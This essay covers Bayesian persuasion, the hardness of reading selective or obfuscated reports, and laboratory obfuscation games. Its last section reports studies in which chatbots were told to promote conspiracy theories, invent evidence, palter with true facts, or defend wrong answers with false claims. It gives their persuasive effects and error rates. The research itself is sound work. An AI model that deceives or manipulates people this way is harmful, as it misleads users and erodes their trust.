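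The proof by Hązła and colleagues uses a variant of the guest-list problem, which is to find a small set of guests such that every quarrel involves at least one of them. It is NP-hard to distinguish guest lists where 85 percent of the guests are enough from lists where 99.9 percent are needed. Hązła and colleagues turn the list into a network containing one person who should be almost certain of one state if 85 percent are enough, and of the other state if 99.9 percent are needed. Even a rough estimate of that person's credence would show which kind of list it is, so estimating the credence is as hard as calculating it exactly.

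Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2018) strengthened the result in *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard*. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a feasible amount of memory, however long it takes, and most researchers believe it is larger than NP.

These are worst-case results, and the 2017 paper doesn't claim that such networks are common. The difficulty comes from sources the listener can't see, and the paper gives a feasible method for networks where anyone who hears a speaker also hears all of that speaker's sources.

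A Bayesian network describes many uncertain quantities by stating how each depends on a few others. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities in these networks is NP-hard, and Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating those probabilities is NP-hard too.

The seating plan shows why approximation doesn't help. Suppose a machine tosses a coin and seats 100 guests at random at three tables. If the coin lands heads, a light comes on when no two enemies share a table. If it lands tails, the light comes on with probability 1 in 10⁵⁰. When the light is on, the probability of heads depends on whether any plan keeps all enemies apart. If one does, the machine had at least a 1 in 5 × 10⁴⁷ chance of finding it, so heads is more than 99 percent likely. If none does, the coin must have landed tails. Anyone who can estimate the probability of heads to within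 40 percentage points can therefore tell whether such a plan exists.

In 2011 Johan Kwisthout and two co-authors argued that approximation does not remove the computational difficulty facing theories that treat the mind as a Bayesian calculator. They argued that proponents of these theories must explain what makes the problems people actually face easier than the hardest ones.

### Deciding beforehand what to accept

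Some listeners don't need a credence. An employer needs to know whether to hire, and she can decide before the interview which evidence will persuade her. Glazer and Rubinstein study rules of this kind. (In an earlier model, by Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, the listener can check one of two aspects of the case for himself.)

The main example has five facts, each equally likely to favour the speaker or not. The listener wants to say yes if at least three favour the speaker, but the speaker has time to show only two. There are 32 equally likely cases, and the listener errs if he says yes when he should say no, or the reverse.

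| Rule | Cases out of 32 that the listener gets wrong |
|---|---|
| Always say no | 16 |
| Accept any two favourable facts | 10 |
| Accept two neighbouring facts (1 and 2, 2 and 3, and so on) | 5 |
| Accept two facts from among 1, 2 and 3, or both 4 and 5 | 4 |

Under the last rule, a speaker with three favourable facts always has two in the same group, so the listener never rejects a good case. He errs only in the four cases where exactly two facts are favourable and they share a group.

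No other fixed rule does better. Take a case with exactly three favourable facts, together with the three cases in which only two of those facts are favourable. Any pair of favourable facts that the speaker can show in the first case, he can also show in one of the other three, so the listener must err in at least one of the four. There are ten such sets of four cases, and no case belongs to more than three of them, so the listener makes at least four errors.

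Bayes' rule alone doesn't lead a listener to this. If speakers show any favourable pair, a wary listener calculates that 16 of the 26 speakers who have one deserve a yes, so he says yes to them all and makes ten errors. Once he announces the groups, speakers who can show a matching pair do so, and 16 of those 20 deserve a yes. The belief limit holds either way, but the announced rule changes what speakers choose to show. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that with yes-or-no decisions the listener doesn't need to commit to the best rule, because there is always an equilibrium in which he wants to follow it.

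Finding the best rule, however, is NP-hard, as Sher (2014) proved in *Persuasion and dynamic communication*. For example, an employer may face qualified applicants who each hold two certificates and, for each certificate, one kind of impostor who holds only that one. Accepting a certificate lets in its impostor, so she wants the shortest list that includes at least one certificate from every qualified applicant. This is the same problem as finding the smallest set of guests that includes at least one party to every quarrel, with certificates as guests and applicants as quarrels.

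An employer might settle for a rule that is nearly as good as the best one, and she can easily get within a factor of two. Accepting everybody is right whenever the applicant is qualified, and rejecting everybody is right whenever he isn't, so one of the two is right at least half the time and therefore at least half as often as the best rule. Hoefer and colleagues prove that, unless P equals NP, no feasible method guarantees a noticeably better factor. For any feasible method, there are therefore collections of evidence for which an almost perfect rule exists but the method finds one that does little better than a coin toss. Liu's judge, who can't reliably do better than always acquitting, is in the same position.

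In Hoefer and colleagues' model, silence makes the sender's problem easy but doesn't help the listener. If he accepts silence, he accepts everyone, and if he rejects it, he still has to decide about all the other reports.

The problem becomes easier when evidence has a simple structure. If nobody holds more than two certificates, Hoefer and colleagues have a feasible method that gets within a factor of 1.1 of the best rule. If every qualified applicant has one certificate that is hardest for impostors to get, Sher's method finds the best rule exactly. The employer demands that certificate, and the applicant knows this in advance.

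Sher also shows that a listener who may ask a question can compute his best strategy efficiently, at least if the states and the pieces of evidence are few enough to list. The speaker says which state he is in, possibly lying. The listener then asks for a randomly chosen piece of evidence that the speaker should have in that state, and says yes only if the speaker produces it. With the five facts, the speaker names three that he says are favourable, and the listener asks to see two of them. A speaker with only two favourable facts succeeds one time in three, which reduces the expected errors from 4 cases in 32 to 3⅓. The question has to be unpredictable, since a speaker who knew which pair he would have to show could lie about the third.

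### Cheap rules for reading silence

A listener who can't do the full calculation may still have a rule of thumb about what a report omits. We can compare the two using the burglary example.

| What the client assumes about omissions | Credence after "tall and left-handed" (3 worlds) | Credence after one finding (4 worlds) | Credence after nothing (1 world) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They mean nothing | 2/3 | 2/5 | 1/4 | 0.48 |
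| The worst that fits the report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No unmentioned finding holds | 1 | 0 | No suspect fits | At least 0.375 |
| No unmentioned finding that would have helped holds | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Assuming the worst keeps the client safe, because no sender can ever raise his credence. If the investigator could prove that the burglar has no beard, she would do so whenever a brother was guilty, and assuming the worst would lead the client to the truth in every case, as it does for Milgrom's buyer. Here she can't prove it, so he gives no credence to a claim that is true two-thirds of the time.

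The problem gets worse when there is no limit to what a sender might be hiding. If Jiang's hedge-fund investors assume that any record they are shown leaves out many earlier losses, a manager does best to show nothing. The investors then rely on their prior beliefs, and a good fund has no way to stand out. Jiang calls this equilibrium trivial and looks for one with more reasonable beliefs.

In that equilibrium, managers sometimes disclose a record that opens with bad weeks they could have cut, and investors treat it as just as good as the trimmed version. Investors would therefore be misled by the plausible assumption that a manager always cuts the early weeks at the point that makes her record look best at face value, where the number of high returns minus the number of low ones is largest. Managers leave in bad weeks because some of them have records so poor that any stretch looks worse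 at face value than an empty record. If they all showed nothing, investors would think very badly of an empty record, and those with only slightly more low returns than high ones would do better to show everything. Jiang gives a step-by-step procedure for working out the investors' response, so the wary reading is workable in this case, where the manager chooses only where to cut.

Treating everything unmentioned as false is dangerous in a different way. When the client hears "tall and left-handed", he concludes that the burglar has no beard and becomes certain that a brother did it. He is certain in three worlds, but the belief limit allows only two.

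The rule in the last row of the table gives the same answers as the full calculation with very little computation. The client goes through the findings once, marks height and left-handedness as helpful to the investigator, and assumes that either one is false if she leaves it out. This works because both findings help her whatever else she reports. The rule can fail when findings interact. For example, if the findings are that the burglar drives and that he works nights, which help her claim only together, the client marks both as unhelpful and draws no conclusion from her silence. His estimate then stays at 25 percent when it should be 20.

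The manager's puzzle shows that the error can be much larger. Each worker's fact is helpful by itself, so a listener who hears only G assumes the missing facts are false and becomes certain of the claim. He is right if the puzzle has a solution, but if it has none, his credence should be about 52 percent, the same as a face-value listener's. Each shortcut gives the right answer for one kind of puzzle, and telling the two kinds apart is the hard problem he wanted to avoid.

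The client can prevent omissions, rather than interpret them, by asking about all three findings. If the investigator answers truthfully, "tall, left-handed, no beard" identifies the brothers, and any other set of answers clears them. If the client may ask only one question, he can ask about the beard. "Yes" takes his credence to 0, and "no" leaves suspects 1, 2, 5 and 7 and takes it to 1/2. The average is again 0.25. When the questions are fixed in advance, the investigator can't select which findings to report, so the client can correctly take her answers at face value without modeling her strategy. A fixed list therefore protects the belief limit with little computation.

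With the list, the listener misses anything he didn't think to ask about. In the example he knows all three findings and what each implies, but a patient who questions a drug company may not know which measurements matter. Asking only about the beard also leaves the listener at 1/2 when the burglar is suspect 5 or 7, though the investigator's choice of what to report would have revealed the burglar.

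Because the investigator is truthful, the client has another shortcut that Sher's listener lacks. He can ask her outright whether a brother did it and treat a refusal to answer as a no. This recovers unravelling without any calculation, provided that the investigator knows the answer and the client knows that she does. If there is only an even chance that she knows, she will sometimes refuse because she doesn't know, and the claim is still true one time in seven when she refuses.

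A client who hires the same investigator for hundreds of burglaries can also record how often her claims turn out true, as Jain and Perchet's listener does with forecasts. Reports drawn from 40 findings will hardly ever repeat, so he has to group them, for instance by how many findings she mentions. In the burglary example, her claims turn out true 2/3 of the time when she mentions two findings and never when she mentions one or none, so he stays calibrated.

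## True reports made hard to read

The client who asks about all three findings can use the answers because each is a single word. But a sender who has to answer every question can still choose the form of her answers. A lender can state the cost of a loan as one figure or spread it over nine pages of fees and penalties, and both versions are true. Economists call the second approach obfuscation, giving true information in a form that is hard or infeasible to process.

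### Twenty numbers that add up to two

In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) built a laboratory game in which the sender can sway the receiver only by making a report hard to read. A computer draws a secret number from 1 to 10, each equally likely, and shows it to the sender. The receiver then guesses the number and earns more the closer he gets. The sender earns more the higher the guess, whatever the number is. Each can earn at most about 73 cents a round.

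The sender chooses only the length of her report, from 1 to 20 numbers. The computer fills it with whole numbers between −10 and 10 that add up to the secret number, so she cannot lie or stay silent. If the secret number is 3, a report of length one is "3", and a report of length four might be "9, −4, −7, 5". The receiver has 60 seconds to add up the numbers and guess. Afterwards both players learn the secret number, the report's length and the guess.

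The main sessions had 294 participants, none older than 25, at a Harvard Business School laboratory. Each played 30 rounds, and the computer drew new pairs and roles every round, so everybody gained experience in both roles.

Senders often wrote long reports, even though by the logic of unravelling only a sender with a 1 has any reason to. A receiver who follows that logic should guess 1 on seeing a long report. Senders kept their reports to five numbers or fewer in less than half of the rounds, and the average length was 9.7. Most senders with a 1 or a 2 chose the maximum of 20, while most with a 9 or a 10 chose a single number. For the numbers in between, about a third of reports had 15 numbers or more, and that share did not fall with practice.

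The receivers' median guess was correct for every one of the ten secret numbers, but their errors mostly favoured the senders. When the secret number was 1, the average guess was too high by 1.18, and when it was 10, the average guess was too low by only 0.40. Some error is inevitable at both ends, because guesses can only be too high when the number is 1 and too low when it is 10, but the upward errors were much bigger. Among reports of 15 numbers or more, the secret number averaged 3.7 and the guess 4.2, whereas a calibrated receiver's guesses would have averaged about 3.7.

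This made obfuscation profitable. Jin and colleagues measure senders' expected earnings as the amount above the lowest possible payment. By this measure, senders with a 2 earned 71 percent more than they would have if receivers had always known the number, and senders with a 10 earned 4 percent less. Receivers earned 30 to 33 percent less than they would have with full information.

Senders with a low number still chose short reports 16 percent of the time, passing up the profit. Receivers may have tried to reward this. When a short report revealed a 1, their guesses were off by 0.6 on average, more than for other numbers. People who sent short reports about low numbers were also more likely to guess one too high when they received such a report.

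### Naive about the sender or too sure of the sum

Economic models of obfuscation usually assume a receiver who doesn't ask why the report is complicated. Jin and colleagues call this naivety, and the face-value listener makes the same mistake. Their rival explanation is that the receiver knows why the report is complicated but trusts his own arithmetic too much.

Suppose that 5 in every 100 long reports add up to 7 and the other 95 add up to lower numbers. Suppose also that the receiver's sums are right 70 percent of the time, and that a wrong sum is equally likely to be any of the other nine numbers. He adds up a long report and gets 7.

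| Receiver | Believes his sums are right | Believes long reports hide a 7 | Credence that the number is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wary | 70% of the time | 5% of the time | 52.5% |
| Naive | 70% of the time | 10% of the time, like any other number | 70% |
| Overconfident | 95% of the time | 5% of the time | 90% |

The wary receiver reasons that a sender with a 7 would probably have said so plainly, so a sum of 7 is nearly as likely to come from a slip as from a real 7. The overconfident receiver reasons the same way about senders but thinks he hardly ever slips. He gets a sum of 7 from 6.7 percent of long reports, and each time he is 90 percent sure that the 7 is real. Under the belief limit, his confidence in a claim with a prior of 5 percent can reach 90 percent at most 5.6 percent of the time.

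Jin and colleagues tried to tell the two explanations apart by asking participants what they believed. After the last round, participants estimated that the number behind a report of 16 to 20 numbers averaged 2.5. The true average was 3.6, and their own guesses had averaged 4.2. They were therefore too suspicious of long reports in general, yet guessed too high when they had one in front of them.

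Next, 160 participants took an arithmetic test, each adding up four sets of 20 numbers. They earned $4 if they got a randomly chosen question right. Sixty-four percent got at least three right, but 72.5 percent thought they had. But they didn't overestimate others, guessing that the average person had got 2.69 right, which was exactly the true figure.

Finally, Jin and colleagues used the error rates from the arithmetic test to simulate receivers, then compared the simulated guesses with the real ones for reports of 15 numbers or more.

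| | Low numbers | Middle numbers | High numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual average error | +0.77 | +0.10 | −0.89 |
| Simulated: correct beliefs about senders and about own accuracy | +0.71 | −0.18 | −1.66 |
| Simulated: naive | +0.87 | +0.09 | −0.82 |
| Simulated: overconfident | +0.75 | +0.02 | −0.90 |

Receivers who made arithmetic errors but allowed for them properly would have been far more sceptical of high sums than the real receivers were. Assuming either naivety or overconfidence improves the model's fit about equally well, because naive and overconfident receivers both answer with their own sum. Only the receivers' stated beliefs distinguish the two explanations, and the 2018 paper uses them to attribute the lack of scepticism to overconfidence.

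I would not put much weight on that verdict, were it not for the contrast with silence described below.

Participants answered the questions about beliefs after 30 rounds and were not rewarded for their answers, so the answers may not show what they were thinking as they played. In regressions on mistakes in the game, overconfident participants did not make significantly larger mistakes, and people who did badly on the arithmetic test made slightly smaller ones. In the published article, *Complex Disclosure* (2022), Jin, Luca and Martin make the weaker claim that receivers could be naive or overconfident.

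### Silence is easier to learn to read

In a companion experiment by the same team, the sender could show her number or stay silent. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that senders disclosed good numbers and withheld bad ones, and that many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average.

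When players of the silence game learned the truth after every round, their behaviour eventually moved towards full disclosure. The same feedback didn't have this effect in the game with long reports. Over 30 rounds, receivers lost about half of their tendency to guess too high on long reports, but senders still gained from obfuscation at the end. Receivers' mistakes were about the same size in sessions without any feedback.

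One reason may be that a receiver who is told nothing can only consider the sender's motives, and after a few bad surprises he learns what to infer from silence. By contrast, a receiver who has added up 20 numbers has his own answer, which is usually correct, and he can dismiss an error as a slip. Jin and colleagues point to research suggesting that people learn more readily from good news about their own abilities than from bad news.

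*Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes a follow-up in which receivers see at once which of several attributes a sender has shown and which it has hidden. The idea is that this pattern may help them work out why an attribute is missing.

### Annual reports and shop prices

Outside the laboratory, nobody sees the secret number. A complicated document might be hiding something, or its subject might be complicated.

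It is hard to tell whether companies make their reports difficult to read on purpose. The average annual report filed with American regulators grew from about 30,000 words in 2000 to 42,000 in 2013, and General Electric's for 2014 had 103,484 words on 257 pages. Researchers often measure readability by the Fog index, which combines sentence length with the share of long words to estimate roughly how many years of schooling a reader needs. In 2008 the accounting researcher Feng Li reported that companies with lower earnings file longer reports with worse Fog scores. These companies could be obscuring bad results, or it could be that losses, lawsuits and closures take more explaining than steady profits. Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald objected in 2014 that the index is a poor measure for business documents, because investors know most of the long words in them.

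*Strategic complexity in disclosure*, a later paper, sorts companies into ten groups by how the share price reacted to their news. Companies with very good or very bad news wrote more complex reports than those in between. In the model offered to explain this, managers with bad news write to confuse, while managers with very good news write complex reports because these carry more information. An investor who treated every difficult report as bad news would then misjudge some of the companies with the best news. The differences are tiny, however. The ten groups' average Fog scores are all above 19 and lie within a quarter of a point of one another.

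CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Guiding Through the Fog* (2015) describes evidence against the idea that companies write hard-to-read reports to confuse investors. Companies with long, hard-to-read annual reports issue more earnings forecasts and more of the short filings that announce major events. The link is stronger where the financial statements come with a larger drop in the liquidity of the company's shares. Managers who wanted to confuse investors would have little reason to disclose more, though they can choose which forecasts to issue.

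Prices are a clearer example, because a price is one number and a seller who presents it as several has chosen to. In 2009 Glenn Ellison and Sara Fisher Ellison described how online retailers of computer parts responded to a price comparison site. A retailer listed a poor product at a very low price, then persuaded customers who clicked on it to buy a better one at a larger markup. The listed price was true, but most of the profit came from the better product.

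Jin and colleagues review more examples. Some hotels keep compulsory resort fees out of the room rate, and some booking sites search by room rate alone. Customers of an online ticket seller bought more tickets, and more expensive ones, when the seller showed its fees only on the payment page. The company changed only how it showed the fees, so the complexity of the tickets cannot explain the result. Banks' more complex savings products cost more and serve customers worse, but this evidence is weaker because a complex product may cost more to provide.

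All of these customers could have done the calculation with a pocket calculator. In an experiment on sales tax, no seller was trying to obscure the price, yet shoppers who knew the tax rate reacted much less to the tax when the shelf price excluded it.

### A judge who makes mistakes

Theorists have asked what a sender should do if she knows that her listener makes mistakes. Their answers depend on where the mistakes occur, as the example of the prosecutor and the judge can show. A judge who makes no mistakes convicts when she thinks a defendant is at least 50 percent likely to be guilty. If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, the prosecutor gets 60 convictions.

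| How the judge errs | Correct credence in guilt that the prosecutor's best inquiry produces | Convictions per 100 defendants |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't | 50% | 60 |
| Her belief moves half as far as it should | 70% | 43 |
| Her belief moves half as far again as it should | 43% | 69 |
| She may acquit unless convicting is clearly better | just over 55% | just under 55 |
| She chooses with random error | 62% | 44 |

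The second and third judges update their beliefs incorrectly, a problem Geoffroy de Clippel and Xu Zhang study in a 2022 paper. If a judge's belief moves only half as far as it should, the inquiry has to justify a belief of 70 percent to bring her from 30 to 50 percent, so the prosecutor can include fewer innocent people. He can include more if the judge overreacts. In both cases, the averaging argument gives a ceiling of p/x instead of p/q, where x is the lowest correct posterior at which the listener's own credence reaches q. For the judge who underreacts, the ceiling is 0.3/0.7.

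This works only if x is well above zero. When the client in the burglary example hears only that the burglar is tall, he takes the report at face value and reaches 40 percent, though the correct figure is 0. For him x is 0, so there is no ceiling. A sender gains little from a listener who always overreacts by the same proportion, but far more from one whose errors depend on how she words the report, because she can look for the wording that produces the largest error.

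The fourth judge is Yang and Zhang's careless listener. Their example of an apple seller shows how fragile the prosecutor's scheme is. The seller uses it on a buyer who wants an apple only if it is more likely good than bad. One apple in three is good, and she sells nearly two thirds of her stock. If the buyer believes that 32 percent of apples are good instead of 33.3, he never buys. A cautious seller therefore leaves a margin. In the table, the judge may acquit unless convicting beats acquitting by more than a tenth of the value of a right verdict, so the prosecutor gets about five fewer convictions.

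The possibility of small errors hurts a sender who has to plan for the worst. It also makes her best scheme harder to compute. Yang and Zhang prove that no polynomial-time algorithm always finds the best scheme exactly unless P equals NP.

Feng, Ho and Tang (2023), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, study the last judge. She updates correctly and then chooses with some randomness, making costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. If μ is her credence in guilt and a right verdict is worth 1 to her, she convicts with probability

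1 / (1 + e^(−β(2μ − 1))),

where β measures how careful she is. At β = 0 she tosses a coin, and at very high values she never errs. The table uses β = 10. If the prosecutor kept his old inquiry, this judge would convict only half of the 60 people it points to. He does better by pointing to 30 guilty and 18 innocent defendants, of whom she convicts about 44.

So the careless judge gets a more informative inquiry than the careful one. Feng and colleagues prove in general that when a sender wants the same action whatever the truth is, her best scheme reveals less the more rational the receiver is. They also find that if such a sender doesn't know how careful her receiver is, she can use the scheme designed for a perfectly rational one and still get at least half of what she could have got by knowing, provided that the scheme reveals the unfavourable states openly. A sender whose interests depend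 on the truth has no such guarantee.

Random error can help the sender. Suppose only 5 in 100 defendants are guilty. An errorless judge would convict at most 10, but a judge with β = 1 convicts about 29 without hearing any evidence. She still updates correctly, so her beliefs obey the belief limit, but that limit no longer caps how often she acts as if she believed the claim.

Jin and colleagues fitted a version of this random-choice model to their receivers. The model predicted the pattern of high and low guesses reasonably well, but they point out that it couldn't explain why people made those mistakes.

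### Tiresome sums and infeasible ones

Adding up 20 numbers is dull, but anybody can do it with a few more minutes or a calculator. A buyer who has to search a bank's list for hidden clusters of bad loans could not find them however patient they were, so the laboratory results apply only partly to such cases.

The best evidence concerns a step that needs no arithmetic. To protect himself, a receiver only had to notice that a report was long and remember who sends long reports. Participants could describe this pattern when asked, had played the sender themselves, and saw the truth after every round, but they still didn't use the pattern enough. A buyer of mortgage securities has to take the same step, from "I cannot check this" to "why did the bank make it so hard to check?", usually with much less help. However, the players were young and the stakes were cents, and professional buyers may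 be warier.

The overconfidence result may not carry over to every infeasible problem. Somebody who fails to factor a 1,000-digit number knows that he has failed, so he has no answer of his own to trust. He is more like a receiver who faces silence, and the silence experiment suggests that such people can learn to be suspicious if they find out the truth often enough. The dangerous cases are those in which an easy calculation gives a plausible answer. A buyer who runs a standard simulation on a rigged pool gets a number, just as the receiver with 20 figures does, and he cannot tell from it that the hard part is missing. No experiment described here tests that case.

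The game also let every honest sender report a single number, which is why unravelling should have worked and why a long report was a reason for suspicion. An honest bank may have no such simple proof to offer, and these experiments don't show how people behave when honest and dishonest reports are equally hard to read.

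## Chatbots told to persuade with accurate claims

In the game with secret numbers, a computer wrote the sender's report and she chose only its length. A chatbot chooses which facts to present, how many, and in what order, and it adapts its argument when the listener objects. Several research teams have measured how much such conversations change people's beliefs, and one of them told the chatbot to make only true claims.

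### One chatbot with and without permission to lie

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Those who answered between 25 and 75 exchanged up to ten messages with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, then rated it again. The paper first appeared in January 2026 as *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. The new title adds the truth constraint, which shrinks the effect.

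The first three studies used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Its instructions allowed it to invent evidence in two of them and required it to persuade with only accurate and truthful arguments in the third. An AI fact-checker scored the chatbot's claims from 0 to 100, and Costello and colleagues count claims scoring below 40 as clearly false.

| Chatbot | Belief change when it argued for / against the theory | Average accuracy of its claims, for / against | Clearly false claims, for / against |
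|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards, free to invent | +13.6 / −12.1 | 65.0 / 77.2 | 26.5% / 11.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, free to invent | +11.9 / −12.9 | 67.5 / 87.0 | 22.8% / 4.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o, accurate arguments only | +4.55 / −10.98 | 85.6 / 89.9 | 5.9% / 4.0% |

The truth instruction cut the chatbot's power to promote a theory by more than half but reduced its power to debunk one only slightly. Part of the drop came from the chatbot changing sides. It didn't argue for the theory in 14.8 percent of the conversations where it was told to. Costello and colleagues read 60 of these conversations and found that the chatbot often started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points when the chatbot changed sides.

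In the other 85 percent of conversations, the chatbot did argue for the theory and raised belief in it by between 7 and 8 points, which is 64 percent of the effect it had when it was free to invent claims. Costello and colleagues attribute the overall reduction largely to the conversations in which the chatbot changed sides, but their figures suggest that weaker arguments accounted for roughly four of the approximately seven points lost, and the changes of side for three.

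They attribute the remaining effect to paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. For example, a chatbot arguing that the Moon landings were staged could truthfully say that NASA erased its original tapes of the first moonwalk, without mentioning that broadcasters' recordings survive. The investigator in the burglary example could only leave findings out, but *JANUS* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots that distort matters while staying factually grounded, cites earlier research in which the order of arguments and the precision of numbers also changed people's impressions.

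The chatbot in the third study was not quite a truthful sender, because 5.9 percent of its claims were clearly false. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, which works out to one false claim in most conversations. These falsehoods probably don't explain the effect, because belief still rose by 5.1 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. The accuracy scores depend on another AI model, Perplexity's Sonar Pro, which searches the web and has agreed well with professional fact-checkers in earlier work. But scoring claims one at a time won't catch a misleading selection of true ones. Costello and colleagues did not preregister the third study separately, so they label its results exploratory.

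### What the listeners got wrong

The fact-checker also rated the theories themselves, judging 91 percent false, 2 percent true and the rest unclear. Even if all the unclear ones were true, the belief limit would let a calibrated listener give a credence of 25 percent or more to at most 36 in 100 of them. Every participant's rating was already above 25 before the conversation, because the researchers admitted only people who were unsure. A slider rating is only roughly a probability, but that can't explain such a wide gap. The participants were not calibrated about these theories, so the limit did not protect them.

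The averages alone would not show this. When people update correctly, their new beliefs average to their prior belief, and in the second study the changes nearly cancelled. Belief in the theory rose 11.9 points among participants who heard a case for it and fell 12.9 points among those who heard a case against it. But the side each participant heard was chosen at random, so the chatbot's side was no evidence of whether the theory was true. A wary listener who knew this would have expected a fluent case either way, and would have changed his belief only if the facts were stronger or weaker than he expected. The consent form warned participants that information in the study might be inaccurate, but those who heard a case for the theory learned only afterwards that the chatbot had probably misled them.

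With the truth instruction, the two movements no longer cancelled out. Belief fell by an average of 3.2 points across both sides, which is the right direction for nearly all of these theories.

People who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction the chatbot argued, while frequent users of AI moved less. Political views, religion and age made no reliable difference. Large changes of mind were more common toward the truth than away from it. In the first study, 16 percent of those who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it.

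After one chatbot had argued for a theory, the researchers had a second chatbot rebut the false claims one by one. In the first study, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. There is much less to correct in this way when nearly every claim is true. Costello and colleagues make the same point about fact-checkers, who cannot flag accurate statements.

### Thirty-seven claims in fourteen minutes

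The best evidence suggests that these conversations persuade people through the amount of information they contain. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had chatbots argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, each using one of eight strategies. Chatbots told to supply facts and evidence were the most persuasive, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those simply told to be persuasive. Appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction, and tailoring the argument to personal information never added more than one point.

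In the preprint of that paper, each extra checkable claim was associated with an estimated 0.30 more points of persuasion, but the extra claims were less reliable. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the chatbot made 22 claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate, compared with the usual 5.6 claims, 16 percent of them inaccurate.

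The inaccuracy seems to be a side effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive. A sender may therefore lose little persuasive power by giving up lies, as long as it can find enough true facts that support its position. True facts that support a conspiracy theory are presumably scarcer than true facts about tax policy, which may be why the truth instruction made Costello's chatbot so much less persuasive.

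A second team, with some of the same members, compared chatbots with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The study included 18,978 written conversations, most of them about British policy. Participants did not know whether they were writing to a person or a machine. The chatbots moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, and 5.6 points further than the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also beat 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing.

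| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Checkable claims per conversation | Points behind the full-speed chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | about 3 | 6.0 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | about 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Chatbots slowed to human pace | 55 | 92 | about 12 | 4.2 |
| Chatbots at full speed | 294 | under 1 | about 37 | 0 |

(The debaters' claim counts follow from a reported rise of 1.6 claims, or 54 percent, after coaching.)

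The median conversation took 14 minutes and had six exchanges, so a listener received about 1,760 words from a full-speed chatbot. Reading them at a typical 240 words a minute takes more than seven minutes. That leaves under seven minutes for 37 claims, or 11 seconds each, even if the listener typed his replies instantly. If looking up one claim takes two minutes, looking up all 37 would take an hour and a quarter. The chat also closed if either side was inactive for four minutes, so a listener who stopped to check more than two claims in a row would have been disconnected.

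Time was even tighter in Costello's third study. The chatbot wrote an average of 1,250 words per conversation, and the median conversation lasted 5.3 minutes, about as long as it should take just to read those words.

Listeners also did not sense errors in the contest with the debaters, where the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners thought their partner had lied. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with a sense of having learned a lot. A listener who checked all 37 claims of a truthful sender would still have to work out what it had left out, without the list of possible findings that the client in the burglary example had.

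### Is it really the number of facts?

Across the groups in the contest, the number of claims closely predicts persuasion, and slowing the chatbots down eliminated their lead over the coached debaters. But the slowed chatbots still made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and were no more persuasive, so the number of claims does not seem to be all that matters. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjust for the number of claims, people are about 1.4 points more persuasive than machines, an estimate just short of statistical significance. Slowing the chatbots also changed the length of each message and the wait for it, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of claims.

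The results don't show why more claims persuade more. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular listener. Listeners might also mistakenly take the list at face value, treating its length as a sign of a strong case. A chatbot that can argue either side for 14 minutes will produce a long list whatever the truth is, so a wary listener would learn nothing from its length.

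Chatbots can also persuade when few facts are known. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments in the days after the July 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life and the September 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk. The public knew almost nothing about Trump's attacker then. A chatbot arguing against conspiracy theories about the two attacks still lowered belief in them by about 7 points compared with a conversation about something else, and by about 6 points compared with reading a list of the known facts. In the Trump case it relied less on evidence than chatbots usually do when debunking older theories, and more on urging caution while little was known. The participants already believed in a conspiracy, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 11 to 13 points for people who were unsure.

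In September 2026 the team that ran the contest with the debaters again asked the people who had talked about policy for their opinions, five to ten months after those conversations. The chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a level the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

Political loyalties also move less than opinions on policy. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment published in *Nature* in which a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her in about six minutes.

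### When the truth has an advantage

If people were better at recognising good arguments than bad ones, a sender arguing for the truth would have an advantage even with a listener who checks nothing. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) tests this with questions that have right answers. Students answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to defend and allowed it to make false claims.

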